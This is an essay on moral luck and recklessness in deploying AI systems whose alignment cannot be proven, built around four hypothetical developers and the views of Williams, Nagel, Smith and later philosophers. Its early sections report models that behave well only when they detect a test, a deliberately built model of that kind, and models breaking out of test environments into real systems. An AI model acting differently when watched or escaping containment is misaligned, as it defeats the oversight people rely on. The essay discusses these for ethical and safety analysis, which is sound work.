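# Moral luck and recklessness when AI developers deploy systems that turn out aligned

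## What is the case, and why is it a problem of moral luck?

Moral luck is the problem of whether chance can change how much praise or blame a person deserves. Its name comes from two papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in the 1970s. In a stock example, two people drive home drunk, and one of them hits a child who happens to be in the road. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when a company knowingly exposes other people to danger by deploying a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system that it cannot show is safe, and the system then does no harm. Some would say the good outcome means the company is not to blame, while others would say the company behaved just as badly as a rival that took the same chance and caused a disaster.

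### Why a system can be aligned without anyone being able to show it

An AI system is aligned if its developers and the public could accept its aims and behaviour, including when nobody is checking. Developers cannot simply write this in. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes AI as "grown more than designed": engineers repeat one optimisation step an enormous number of times, producing a system whose overall workings nobody can fully describe. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to do the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unlike anything in its training. Value alignment is harder to be sure of because it depends partly on how the system behaves in situations its developers have not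 seen.

A developer can test a system and still not know whether it is aligned. Suppose one system behaves well everywhere and another behaves well only when it detects a test. As long as the detection works, both get a perfect score, so the developer cannot tell from the score which one it has built.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) turned this thought into a formal result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. Let θ be a hypothesis about how the system behaves in every possible situation, and let E be a finite programme of tests. Each hypothesis implies a probability distribution, P_θ, over the results that testers could observe under E. The tests verify θ only if no rival hypothesis θ′ implies the same distribution. Suppose the system's behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries information about whether a test is under way (formally, the mutual information I(Z; E) is greater than zero).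 Given certain assumptions about how flexible the system is and what the testers can see, rivals with the same distribution exist. Good results then show only that the system belongs to a class of systems that behave well under test, of which the aligned system is one member. To show that the others can be built, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied when the signs of a test were explicit and diverged when they were not.

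The result applies only to behavioural evidence, so inspecting a system's internals might still distinguish between the candidates. Testing is still useful because it catches real failures, and a developer can have better or worse grounds for thinking its system is aligned even without proof.

Current models seem to meet the condition about detecting tests, at least in part. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. In one audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little idea of how much that awareness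 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. OpenAI's main additional safeguard has been to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Pachocki reports that the company's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing".

A developer has finished a system and has mostly reassuring evidence, but no proof, that it is aligned. If the developer goes ahead, this is an unconfirmed deployment, which means putting a system to use, publicly or inside the company, when the available evidence cannot show that it is aligned. Internal use counts because a system can do damage before any customer uses it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm as less likely from external use than from internal use.

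The developer could also wait, run more tests, or restrict what the system can reach, though waiting has drawbacks too. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them to defend against other, dangerous AI, but he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Whatever the developer does, it is deciding how much danger to accept on behalf of people who mostly have no say.

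### Four developers

The case involves four imaginary AI developers. A and B have the same test results and the same doubts, and each deploys its system despite estimating a 10% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. A's system turns out to be aligned, but B's causes a catastrophe. C and D take every reasonable precaution before deploying, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. C's system turns out to be safe, but D's causes a catastrophe.

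| | The system is safe | The system causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles at 10% | Developer A | Developer B |
| Takes every reasonable precaution | Developer C | Developer D |

The 10% is an evidential probability, meaning how likely the catastrophe is given the developer's evidence. The actual chance may be different. A's system may have been harmless from the day its training ended, but A had no way of knowing that.

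Comparing A with B tests whether luck matters, since the two developers made the same choice on the same evidence and only the outcomes differ. Comparing A with C tests whether care matters, since both outcomes are good but the developers differ in what they did beforehand. Someone who judges purely by results has to rank A level with C and above D, the careful developer whose system failed. Ranking A above D is hard to defend, so results are probably not all that matters. They might still matter somewhat, and comparing A with B tests whether they do.

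A was lucky in Nagel's sense, even though the safe outcome had a nine in ten chance on A's own figures. People do not usually call such a likely outcome lucky, but Nagel, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains, takes luck to operate wherever control is lacking. Once A had deployed on that evidence, it could not control whether the system proved safe, and B was in the same position.

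### The Control Principle and the four kinds of luck

If A and B deserve the same verdict, the reason is probably the Control Principle, which holds that people can be morally assessed for something only to the extent that it depends on factors within their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) draws the corollary that if nothing separates two people except things that neither could control, they should get the same moral verdict. The principle fits much of our ordinary thinking. If a woman steps on your toes and you then learn that somebody pushed her, your urge to blame her mostly disappears.

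Moral luck occurs when someone is correctly judged, morally, for something that depends largely on factors outside their control. This definition is stricter than Nagel's, which requires only that we continue to judge people for such things, as we plainly do. Under the stricter definition, moral luck exists only if those judgments are correct, which is disputed.

Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck:

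- Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Two would-be murderers fire, and one of the intended victims trips just as the bullet arrives at head height.
- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situation a person happens to face. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany might have led an exemplary life if an employer had sent them to Argentina in 1929.
- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character. A man who runs away instead of saving his child acts from a cowardice that his genes and upbringing helped to produce.
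- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what a person does. Even the would-be murderer's decision to fire has causes that reach back before anything he controlled, which is the old problem of free will. Some philosophers think this kind adds nothing to circumstantial and constitutive luck taken together.

A and B differ in resultant luck. Three statements about them are each plausible, and they cannot all be true:

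1. Two agents deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in things outside their control.
2. A and B differ only in things outside their control.
3. B deserves more blame than A.

The second is true by construction, so the clash is between the Control Principle and the ordinary judgment that B is worse. People make similar judgments outside AI. They blame murderers more than people who try to murder and fail, and drunk drivers who kill a child more than those who get home on an empty road. In the AI case, B's executives would probably face public fury and prosecution, while A's would carry on with their work.

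Giving up the third statement looks like the easy way out. Adam Smith held that all praise and blame must in the end belong to the intention, and A and B had the same intention. The trouble is that luck affects intentions as well. Take A and C, whose difference seems to lie entirely within their control, since C chose to be careful. Perhaps C had patient investors and A did not, or perhaps C's founder is anxious by temperament. If luck in outcomes cannot count against B, it is not obvious why luck in circumstances or character should count against A. Nagel thought that if one keeps going in this direction, the area of legitimate moral judgment shrinks to "an extensionless point", and he suspected that the problem had no solution. Anyone who uses the Control Principle to put A and B on a level therefore needs a reason for stopping there. Anyone who keeps the third statement has to explain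 how an event that B did not control can make B more to blame. (Williams came at the subject from the side of success, with a painter modelled on Gauguin whose achievement might justify, after the fact, his having abandoned his family.)

### Four questions that people run together

Some of the disagreement about A is really disagreement about which question is on the table, and there are at least four.

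Whether A acted wrongly depends on what it knew and what else it could have done when it chose to deploy. How blameworthy A is depends on further factors, such as whether it understood the danger, why it went ahead and what pressure it was under. So a developer whose contractor had faked the test results might act wrongly in deploying but deserve little blame for it.

How bad the result was is also a separate question. B's and D's results may be equally terrible, but saying so does not by itself criticise either developer. Similarly, one can be glad that A's system is safe and still think that A should never have released it.

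What the law should do is a separate question, because legislators must consider deterrence and what a prosecutor can prove as well as blame. Legal recklessness is roughly the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. That definition describes a state of mind and a risk, so it could in principle fit A as well as B. Yet legal systems often take results into account. American law generally punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal statutes, prescribes the same punishment for at least some attempts as for the completed crime.

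The Control Principle bears most directly on blameworthiness. One can hold that A and B are equally to blame and still accept that B's result was far worse than A's.

### What developers' staff say they know

Blame depends heavily on what a person knew, and the example assumes that A and B know the odds. Some people who build these systems have been unusually open about what they believe.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon considered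 the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said developers have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can "robustly align them", and that they continue because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are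 racing less responsible rivals. One reason to stay, according to Marks, is the hope that safety research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

Marks said he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, and Hubinger's figure is his own estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. Axios' reporters talked with dozens of insiders over months and found the worry genuine. But a sincere estimate can still be inaccurate, and nobody has a track record of predicting events of this kind.

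Others in the field put the risk far lower, some near zero. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Even over a longer period and for a less extreme event than extinction, the median expert's estimate was half of Hubinger's or less. Estimates also change. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026.

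Hubinger's figure differs from the 10% in the example because it covers everything that AI developers anywhere might do over ten years, whereas A and B assign 10% to a single deployment. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in November that "low" was still right for the successor model.

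Whether current systems are aligned is unsettled. In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which an aligned system would not do. Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, but acknowledges as a limit of this argument that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The case of the four developers is therefore partly hypothetical. Companies do deploy powerful systems without proof that they are aligned, but the 10% is an assumption, and nobody can yet say which developers, if any, will turn out to have been in A's position.

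## Can success justify a gamble after the fact?

A developer in A's position may feel that the safe outcome has proved it right. Bernard Williams's "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981; the later version is on the website Information Philosopher) gives the best-known argument that success can sometimes justify a gamble, at least in the eyes of the person who took it. Williams was writing about a painter rather than a company, though, and several of his remarks count against A.

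### Gauguin's choice

Williams criticized a view of morality that he traced to Immanuel Kant. On this view, moral worth depends only on a person's will, so bad luck cannot take it away, and it matters more than any other kind of worth. Williams thought that people find this consoling because the rest of life is so unfair, and that the consolation is false. Most of his paper, however, is about whether a person can look back on a choice and think it justified, which is a broader question than whether the choice was moral.

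His example is a man called Gauguin who leaves his family in order to paint. (According to *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, he resembles a character in Somerset Maugham's novel *The Moon and Sixpence* more than the historical painter.) This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that they will suffer. He goes anyway, because he believes the new life will let him become a real painter. The argument then runs roughly like this:

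1. Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed, because his talent has not yet clearly shown itself.
2. No rule could settle the matter for him in advance. "Great artists may leave their families" is useless to a man who doesn't know whether he is one. A rule for people convinced of their own greatness would reward self-delusion. A rule for people who are reasonably convinced is no better, since it is unclear what reasonable conviction would be here. Williams asks whether Gauguin should consult professors of art.
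3. If Gauguin succeeds, painting will give his later life much of its meaning, so he will not at bottom regret having left. If he fails as a painter, he will have nothing to set against the harm he did.
4. So any justification he has can arrive only with success.

Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out that Williams is careful to conclude only that success gives Gauguin a basis for thinking he was justified. This is weaker than claiming that success justifies him.

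The second step doesn't apply well to AI. Professors of art may be unable to say whether an unproven painter will be great, but a developer can ask outside evaluators to examine its system and decide in advance how much risk is too much. The evidence will be incomplete, as it is for A, but whether the risk was reasonable on that evidence has an answer before anyone knows the result, so there is much less reason to wait for the result before judging.

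### Regret without fault

The third step depends on what Gauguin can regret. Williams coined the term "agent-regret" for the regret people feel about their own actions, as opposed to regret about how things have gone. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger may be horrified, but the driver will feel something different because he did it. His friends will rightly tell him he was not to blame, yet they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily. He may want to do something for the child's family even though nothing could compensate them, and hearing that an insurer had paid them would not settle his mind.

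Developer D is in much the same position as the driver. It took every reasonable precaution, and its system still caused a catastrophe. D's staff should react differently from bystanders, but that does not make them blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this distinction with two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. We might expect the drivers to react differently, but neither seems to deserve a worse moral assessment.

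A has harmed nobody, so it has nothing of this kind to regret. Williams's case of someone who makes a mistake in deciding but succeeds by luck fits A better. Such a person can be glad he acted as he did and still feel "self-reproach or retrospective alarm". A's executives could, and probably should, feel both.

Gauguin's regret also differs from the driver's because it depends on whether he succeeds. Gauguin wishes he had acted differently only if he fails as a painter, while the driver wishes he had acted differently no matter what he later achieves.

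### Which kind of luck is an aligned system?

Some failures of Gauguin's project would not show that he chose wrongly. Williams writes that what would prove him wrong would "not just be that it failed, but that he failed". Suppose Gauguin injures himself on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again. His family has suffered for nothing and he has no justification to offer, but he never finds out whether he had the talent. Williams calls this extrinsic luck, because it comes from outside the project. Intrinsic luck concerns what the project was a bet on, which for Gauguin is mostly whether he is a gifted painter. If he paints for years and the work is poor, the hope that led him to leave was empty and his choice was unjustified.

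Whether A has succeeded in this intrinsic way depends on why its system is aligned. The system may have acceptable aims because A designed its training to produce them, which would resemble Gauguin's turning out to have talent. But alignment may instead be so easy that almost any sensible training would have produced a safe system, in which case A's ideas made no difference. Williams does not discuss success through good extrinsic luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an eccentric critic who finds a way to make Gauguin's mediocre paintings meaningful to people, and suggests that Gauguin would then be neither justified nor unjustified. If easy alignment is like the critic, A is not justified even though its system is safe.

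It may not be like the critic, though. Williams's other example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky. The relationship fails partly because of what Vronsky is like. Williams still counts this as an intrinsic failure, since Anna had staked so much on the relationship itself. (Had Vronsky died in an accident, the failure would have been extrinsic.) A staked a great deal on its existing methods being good enough. If alignment is easy, they were good enough, and that vindicates A in the way that a better-suited Vronsky would have vindicated Anna. A clearer case of extrinsic luck would be a corrupted file that happened to remove a dangerous tendency created by A's training.

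Much therefore depends on how one describes A's project. Easy alignment is a lucky accident if the project was to make a system safe by A's own method, but it is what A was betting on if the project was to release this system and have it go well. Williams offers no rule for choosing between such descriptions, and a developer defending itself will naturally prefer the one that favors it.

In practice, A also could not tell from years of good behaviour which kind of luck it had had. The system might have behaved well because A's method worked, because alignment is easy, or because it has not yet met the situation in which it will misbehave. To claim Williams's sort of justification, A would have to find out why the system is safe, which is close to the understanding A lacked when it deployed it.

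*Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* rejects the idea of intrinsic luck. It argues that a success resulting from conditions internal to a project is not lucky, and that only external luck counts against responsibility. On this view, luck would not justify A in either of two cases. If A's method worked, A should defend itself by showing that the method was good. If something else made the system safe, the success was hardly A's own.

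Williams's partial answer is that Gauguin's talent may be no accident, but it was luck relative to what he had to go on when he decided, since for all he knew he might not have had it. Even if we later conclude that he knew all along, this knowledge gave him no way at the time to tell himself apart from a deluded man. Callcut, in *Living the life authentic*, imagines the successful painter telling himself "I knew I had it in me". A's executives could say the same of their system, but B's could have said it sincerely too on the day they deployed.

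### From one man's family to everyone

Williams thinks that even a successful Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to his family, and that his success gives him no right to have them accept what he says. Williams compares this with politics, where one can approve of a decision and its results while admitting that it had a "moral cost". People whom a politician cheated or injured may still complain, and Williams thinks it patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. He also concedes that Gauguin's justification may not be a moral one. So even if A is like Gauguin, someone who objects that A had no right to endanger them still has a complaint, and A cannot answer it by pointing to the result.

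Williams also considers a trustee who looks after money for young children, and this case is much closer to A's than Gauguin's is, because most of what A stakes belongs to other people. The trustee may not gamble with the money, "even if any profits will certainly go to the infants", and winning does not remove the objection even in part. The same strategy might be acceptable if the money were his own. Nobody appointed A as trustee of other people's safety, but that hardly gives A more freedom to gamble with their lives.

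A developer might reply that a trustee can usually leave the money somewhere safe, whereas in AI every option is dangerous, including waiting while others build worse systems. A trustee who had only risky investments to choose from would indeed have to pick one, but he would still have to pick carefully, and A could have taken the precautions that C took.

Williams also explicitly limits his account to decisions that change what the agent finds significant in life, and so change the standpoint from which he will later look back. It does not cover every very risky decision, or even every risky decision with a lot at stake. Most decisions belong to a series, where he thinks it is reasonable to care more about whether one decided well than about how a particular case turned out, because one will decide the same way again. Developers release one system after another. If A treats its safe result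 as approval of its procedure and takes the same 10% gamble seven times, with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

Perhaps a sufficiently powerful system would count as life-changing for everybody. If A's system cures diseases and makes most people richer, the people who benefit may be unable to wish that A had waited, much as Gauguin cannot wish that he had stayed. But this would show little about whether A was right. Lang reports an example that the philosopher R. Jay Wallace takes from Derek Parfit, about a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. She can foresee that if she comes to love the child, she will be unable to regret her decision, but it may still have been a bad one. And if a gamble like A's ends in human extinction, nobody is left to regret it, so only people for whom such gambles went well can judge them in hindsight.

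### Nagel's political gamblers

Thomas Nagel, whose "Moral Luck" began as a reply to Williams, thought the Gauguin case did not show that morality is subject to luck. Success might determine Gauguin's deepest feelings about what he did, but those feelings need not be moral. If they were moral, Nagel argued, Gauguin could have said in advance that becoming a great painter would justify him and that failing to become one would make what he did unforgivable.

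Nagel thinks genuine moral judgments about results do take this conditional form. Someone who has carelessly left a baby in a running bath knows, as he races upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it has not. He does not need the outcome to give him a new outlook on life before he can judge this, and anyone else could make the same judgment.

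Nagel's political examples resemble A's situation more closely than Gauguin's does, because they involve people who gambled with many lives on incomplete evidence:

- The Decembrists persuaded troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825. Had they established a constitutional government, they would be heroes. They failed, and they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishments that their soldiers suffered.
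- Had the American Revolution ended in bloodshed and harsher repression, Jefferson, Franklin and Washington would still have made a noble attempt. Even so, they could not have avoided blaming themselves for their part in other Americans' suffering.
- Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement of 1938, which let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Had Hitler then died of a heart attack, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but his name would not stand for a great moral disaster.

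Nagel's conclusion is that some decisions cannot be made safe from reproach by deciding well, because "how things turn out determines what he has done". On this view B has done something that A has not. (Whether this makes B more to blame than A is a further dispute.)

The examples help A only to a limited extent. Chamberlain might have averted the disaster by luck, but luck could not have undone his betrayal. Similarly, a safe result would not undo whatever was wrong with exposing people to the danger. Nagel also says that some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right", but he does not specify how risky. A 10% chance of catastrophe looks like a strong candidate, though a developer who sincerely believed that delay was even more dangerous would disagree.

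Revolutionaries also usually need the cooperation of many of the people they endanger. The Decembrists had to persuade their soldiers to revolt, and some could presumably have refused. A can deploy without persuading anyone outside the company, so it lacks even this rough check on whether others think the gamble is worth taking.

Nagel's conditional can serve as a test. A could publish a statement before it deploys: "If our system is safe, we will have been justified; if it kills millions, what we did will be unforgivable." A developer that would be unwilling to say this beforehand is in a weak position to rely on the first half afterwards. Saying it would not make it true, and Nagel is uneasy about such judgments. He grants that it seems rational to set aside whatever happened after the choice and assess the decision "in light of the probabilities", which were the same for A and B.

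### Does the argument work even for Gauguin?

The most basic objection is that whether a choice was justified depends on the information available at the time. To judge Gauguin's decision, we would ask what signs of talent he had shown and whether he had good reason to think his family was holding him back. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who let facts unknown to the agent count towards justification usually look at how things were likely to turn out, not how they did. Relying on luck makes a choice harder to justify. If Gauguin had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, that would count heavily against his decision, however good his later pictures were.

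On this view, Williams confuses being justified with giving a justification. People do cite results when they defend themselves, and sometimes results are all the evidence available. In A's case, the safe outcome is weak evidence that the risk was low. It was 99% likely if the risk was 1% and 90% likely if the risk was 10%, so seeing it favours the 1% figure by only 1.1 to 1.

Williams would answer that this account of rationality cannot explain the lorry driver's regret, since it implies that a driver who had done all he could would have nothing to regret. Brian Rosebury, whose reply the encyclopedia reports, says that real drivers can almost never be sure they did all they could. Perhaps this one could have driven more slowly or had his brakes checked more recently, and it is rational for him to wonder. This reply seems only partly successful, because it turns the driver's regret into a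 suspicion of fault, and Williams was describing someone who is not at fault. But Williams needs to show that results can affect whether the decision to act was a good one, and the driver's regret shows only that they can affect how a person ought to feel about an action.

It is also hard to say what would justify a successful Gauguin. Lang tries six readings and finds problems with all of them. If the value of the paintings justifies him, it should make no difference whether he fails through injury or lack of talent, and the reading no longer covers Anna Karenina, who would have produced nothing comparable. If self-fulfilment justifies him, a contented bad painter would be equally justified. The best reading, Lang thinks, is that success gives Gauguin a new outlook from which he can endorse what he did. But outlooks can get worse as well as better, and a defender of Kant could say that this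 Gauguin is still bound by morality and has simply stopped caring about it in the same way. The same worry applies to companies. A developer that has grown rich and admired since its gamble may well come to think its earlier doubts were timid, and it would probably think so whether or not they were.

In "Moral luck: a postscript", from the 1990s, Williams says he had expected the phrase "moral luck" to sound like a contradiction, because people usually think that part of the point of morality is to shelter us from luck. He thinks his original wording may have encouraged misunderstandings, and he now prefers to keep "morality" for this particular system of ideas and to use "ethics" for any scheme that regulates how people treat one another through informal sanctions and the dispositions they have absorbed. In a passage that Lang quotes, he asks what comfort it would be to someone whom everyone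 hates and despises to learn that these reactions are not moral ones. Lang replies that this makes it harder to see what Gauguin gains from his justification, since his family can still complain about him.

In *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, Crisp says the postscript also suggests that an ethics closer to Aristotle's would have less trouble with luck. Crisp is unpersuaded, because Aristotle seems never to have considered luck in results, and overlooking the problem doesn't solve it. Crisp thinks we should morally judge people by what they will, and that two equally reckless drivers are alike in this respect even if only one of them kills somebody. If so, A and B are alike in this respect too.

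That leaves gratitude, which Williams continued to stress in the postscript. Anyone who is glad that Gauguin's paintings exist has some reason to be glad that he left home, and Williams takes this to count against the idea that moral value is supreme. The argument has some force if Gauguin really could not have painted those pictures at home, although one can reply that the gratitude is misplaced. It has much less force for A, because a system that was safe when A released it would also have been safe after the further tests and precautions that C would have insisted on. A's gamble gained time, which could matter a great deal, for example to patients whom an earlier cure would save. A developer that wants credit for the gamble itself would have to point to benefits of this kind.

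## Is the developer whose gamble succeeds less to blame than the one whose gamble fails?

A developer in A's position can give up the claim that success justified its gamble and still say that it deserves less blame than B, whose gamble killed people. Adam Smith discussed a similar case in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), in which a man throws a large stone over a wall into a public street without warning anyone or caring where it lands. Smith thought the man deserved some punishment even if the stone hit nobody, because he had shown contempt for other people's safety. If the stone killed someone, the old law of Scotland allowed his execution. Smith called this excessively severe, but not wholly at odds with how people feel. Executing a man whose stone had hurt nobody would shock everyone, even though his conduct was just as bad.

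The developer whose gamble succeeds resembles a man whose stone landed in an empty street. Philosophers who reject resultant moral luck think that man is as blameworthy as one whose stone kills someone. Those who accept it think he is less blameworthy, though not blameless.

### The case for blaming A and B equally

Smith divides an action into an intention, a bodily movement and the consequences, and argues that only the intention can deserve blame. The movement can be the same in innocent and guilty acts, since a man who shoots a bird and a man who shoots a person both pull a trigger, and the consequences depend on fortune. Smith observes that everyone accepts this in the abstract but hardly anyone sticks to it in particular cases. When a crime fails, "the joy of our deliverance" softens our view of the person who attempted it, and when it succeeds, our grief hardens it. This plausibly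 explains how the public would react to A and B, but it gives no reason to think that B deserves the extra anger.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norvin Richards and several others explain the difference by arguing that we rarely know exactly what people intended or how committed they were, so we treat results as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider thinks a developer is equally likely to be a gambler, whose system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or a careful developer, whose system has a 1% chance. After a catastrophe, the outsider should be about 91% confident that the developer was a gambler. A safe release would barely change the outsider's initial estimate. So outsiders would have good reason to think worse of B than of A even if the two were equally blameworthy.

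This explanation stops working once we know the facts. An investigator who had read both companies' records would know that they had taken the same risk with their eyes open, and the catastrophe could tell her nothing more about B's attitude. If she still thought B more to blame, something else would have to explain it. (Experiments by the researchers Kneer and Machery suggest that people who compare two such cases directly tend to blame both agents equally.)

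Michael Zimmerman explains what is left by separating the scope of responsibility, which is what a person is responsible for, from its degree, which is how blameworthy the person is. B is responsible for deaths and A is not, so B's responsibility has a wider scope, but the two are blameworthy to the same degree. Peels, in *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck*, applies the distinction to two people who shoot at a target knowing that two young girls are playing nearby. One of the girls comes out of the bushes, and a shot from one of the shooters kills her. That shooter is to blame for killing her as well as for taking the risk. But both took the same risk, so Peels thinks they are equally blameworthy.

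Zimmerman says that "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing" when we evaluate people. Rolffs (2023), in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility*, thinks that scope matters more than this. A murderer acquires duties, such as paying for the funeral, that a failed murderer does not have. It also matters to victims whether they have suffered a natural calamity, an accident or someone's bad deed. Rolffs therefore distinguishes internal responsibility, for what a person wills, from external responsibility, for actions and their outcomes. Both come in degrees, but luck in results affects only external responsibility. This distinction lets us say most of what we want to about B, including that the deaths are its doing and that it owes something to the survivors, without saying that it showed a worse will than A.

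Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, also try to separate blame from things that resemble it. Their drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, both go through a red light, and Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian's drive was a worse event than Arnold's, but a worse event doesn't have to involve more blame, since one earthquake can be worse than another without anybody being to blame. Enoch and Marmor reject the reply that Brian is responsible for killing a person because that is what he did, since they hold that we are responsible for our actions only under some descriptions. If Brian's victim had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but we would be reluctant to hold him responsible for the millions of deaths that followed. So we would need a reason to blame Brian for a killing and not just for reckless driving, and they think any such reason would already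 assume moral luck.

Enoch and Marmor add that it can be right to react differently to two people who are equally blameworthy. A court might punish B more than A to deter others, or because the catastrophe is evidence of how reckless B was. This explains punishment better than it explains resentment. The families of B's victims do not resent B in order to deter anyone, and they would probably still resent B after learning that A had been just as reckless. Enoch and Marmor could reply that the families are entitled to their anger but wrong if they conclude that B deserves more blame than A.

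A newer argument by Matt Talbert (2024), summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns harms with several causes. Two assassins shoot the same man. In one version either bullet would have killed him, and in the other he is hardier and it takes both. Theories of causation disagree about which version gives each assassin the larger part in the death, yet it seems absurd that adopting a new theory should change how blameworthy we think the assassins are. Talbert concludes that the size of a person's causal contribution does not affect their blameworthiness. He infers that the outcome doesn't affect it either, since an outcome could matter only through the person's causal connection to it. But the argument may prove less than Talbert thinks, because B's blameworthiness may depend on whether it caused the deaths at all, even if the size of its share doesn't matter.

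### The case for blaming B more

Michael Moore points out that we resent people who succeed in causing harm more than those who fail, and that we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. When we face a decision, we also feel that its consequences matter to the moral quality of our choice. Moore thinks the best explanation for these feelings is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

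Opponents can explain resentment and guilt in other ways. Smith appeals to grief and relief, and Susan Wolf thinks it can be a virtue to take responsibility for harm beyond one's share of the blame. What we feel before deciding is harder to explain like this, because nothing has happened yet. An executive who lies awake the night before a launch may think that she will have done something terrible if it goes wrong. But executives at both A and B would have had this thought, and they may simply have feared that people would die and that it would be their doing, which Zimmerman can accept is worth fearing.

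Moore also argues that Nagel used "luck" too broadly. Suppose two gunmen fire in the same way from the same distance, and an unexpected and unusually strong wind deflects one of the bullets. We would not ordinarily say that the gunman who hit his target was lucky, even though he did not control the wind. Moore thinks morality should be immune to luck only when "luck" means freak events. On that understanding, B has little excuse, because a catastrophe with a 10% chance is not a freak event, and B had identified that very danger.

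Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, argues that the Control Principle does not require us to assess A and B equally. The principle allows us to assess B for the deaths it caused, because they depended on its decision to deploy, which it controlled. We cannot assess A for deaths that never happened. The corollary that people who differ only in what they cannot control deserve the same assessment does require equal treatment, but Hanna denies that it follows from the principle.

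The usual reason for believing the corollary is that moral luck would be unfair. Hanna replies that we can distribute praise and blame fairly or unfairly, but we don't distribute blameworthiness, which helps determine what a fair distribution would be. This reply somewhat weakens the case for the corollary, but it doesn't show that results affect blameworthiness. Hanna mainly discusses luck in circumstances and is less certain about luck in results, conceding that there may be something special about it.

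Many people still feel that A and B must be equally to blame. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, which draws on the book *In Defense of Moral Luck*, Hartman adapts an explanation from John Greco. We judge what people deserve praise or blame for, and we separately judge how good or bad they are, based partly on what they do and partly on what they would freely do in many other situations. A reckless driver who kills someone is no worse a person than one who gets home safely, and Hartman thinks we mistakenly conclude from this that the driver who kills is also no more to blame.

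Hartman and Zimmerman agree that A and B showed the same disregard for other people and that only B is responsible for deaths. Zimmerman thinks the disregard alone determines how blameworthy each developer is, while Hartman thinks the deaths make B more blameworthy.

### What this means for the careful developers

Whether results matter is a different question from how they matter, and the answer to the second affects D more than anyone else.

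| | A: gambled, safe | B: gambled, catastrophe | C: careful, safe | D: careful, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results do not affect blame | To blame | As much to blame as A | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Results make an existing fault more blameworthy | To blame | More to blame than A | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Causing great harm is blameworthy in itself | To blame | More to blame than A | Not to blame | To blame |

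A deserves blame in every row. The table assumes that C and D took enough precautions to make their releases reasonable, which is open to serious question when the possible harm is so great.

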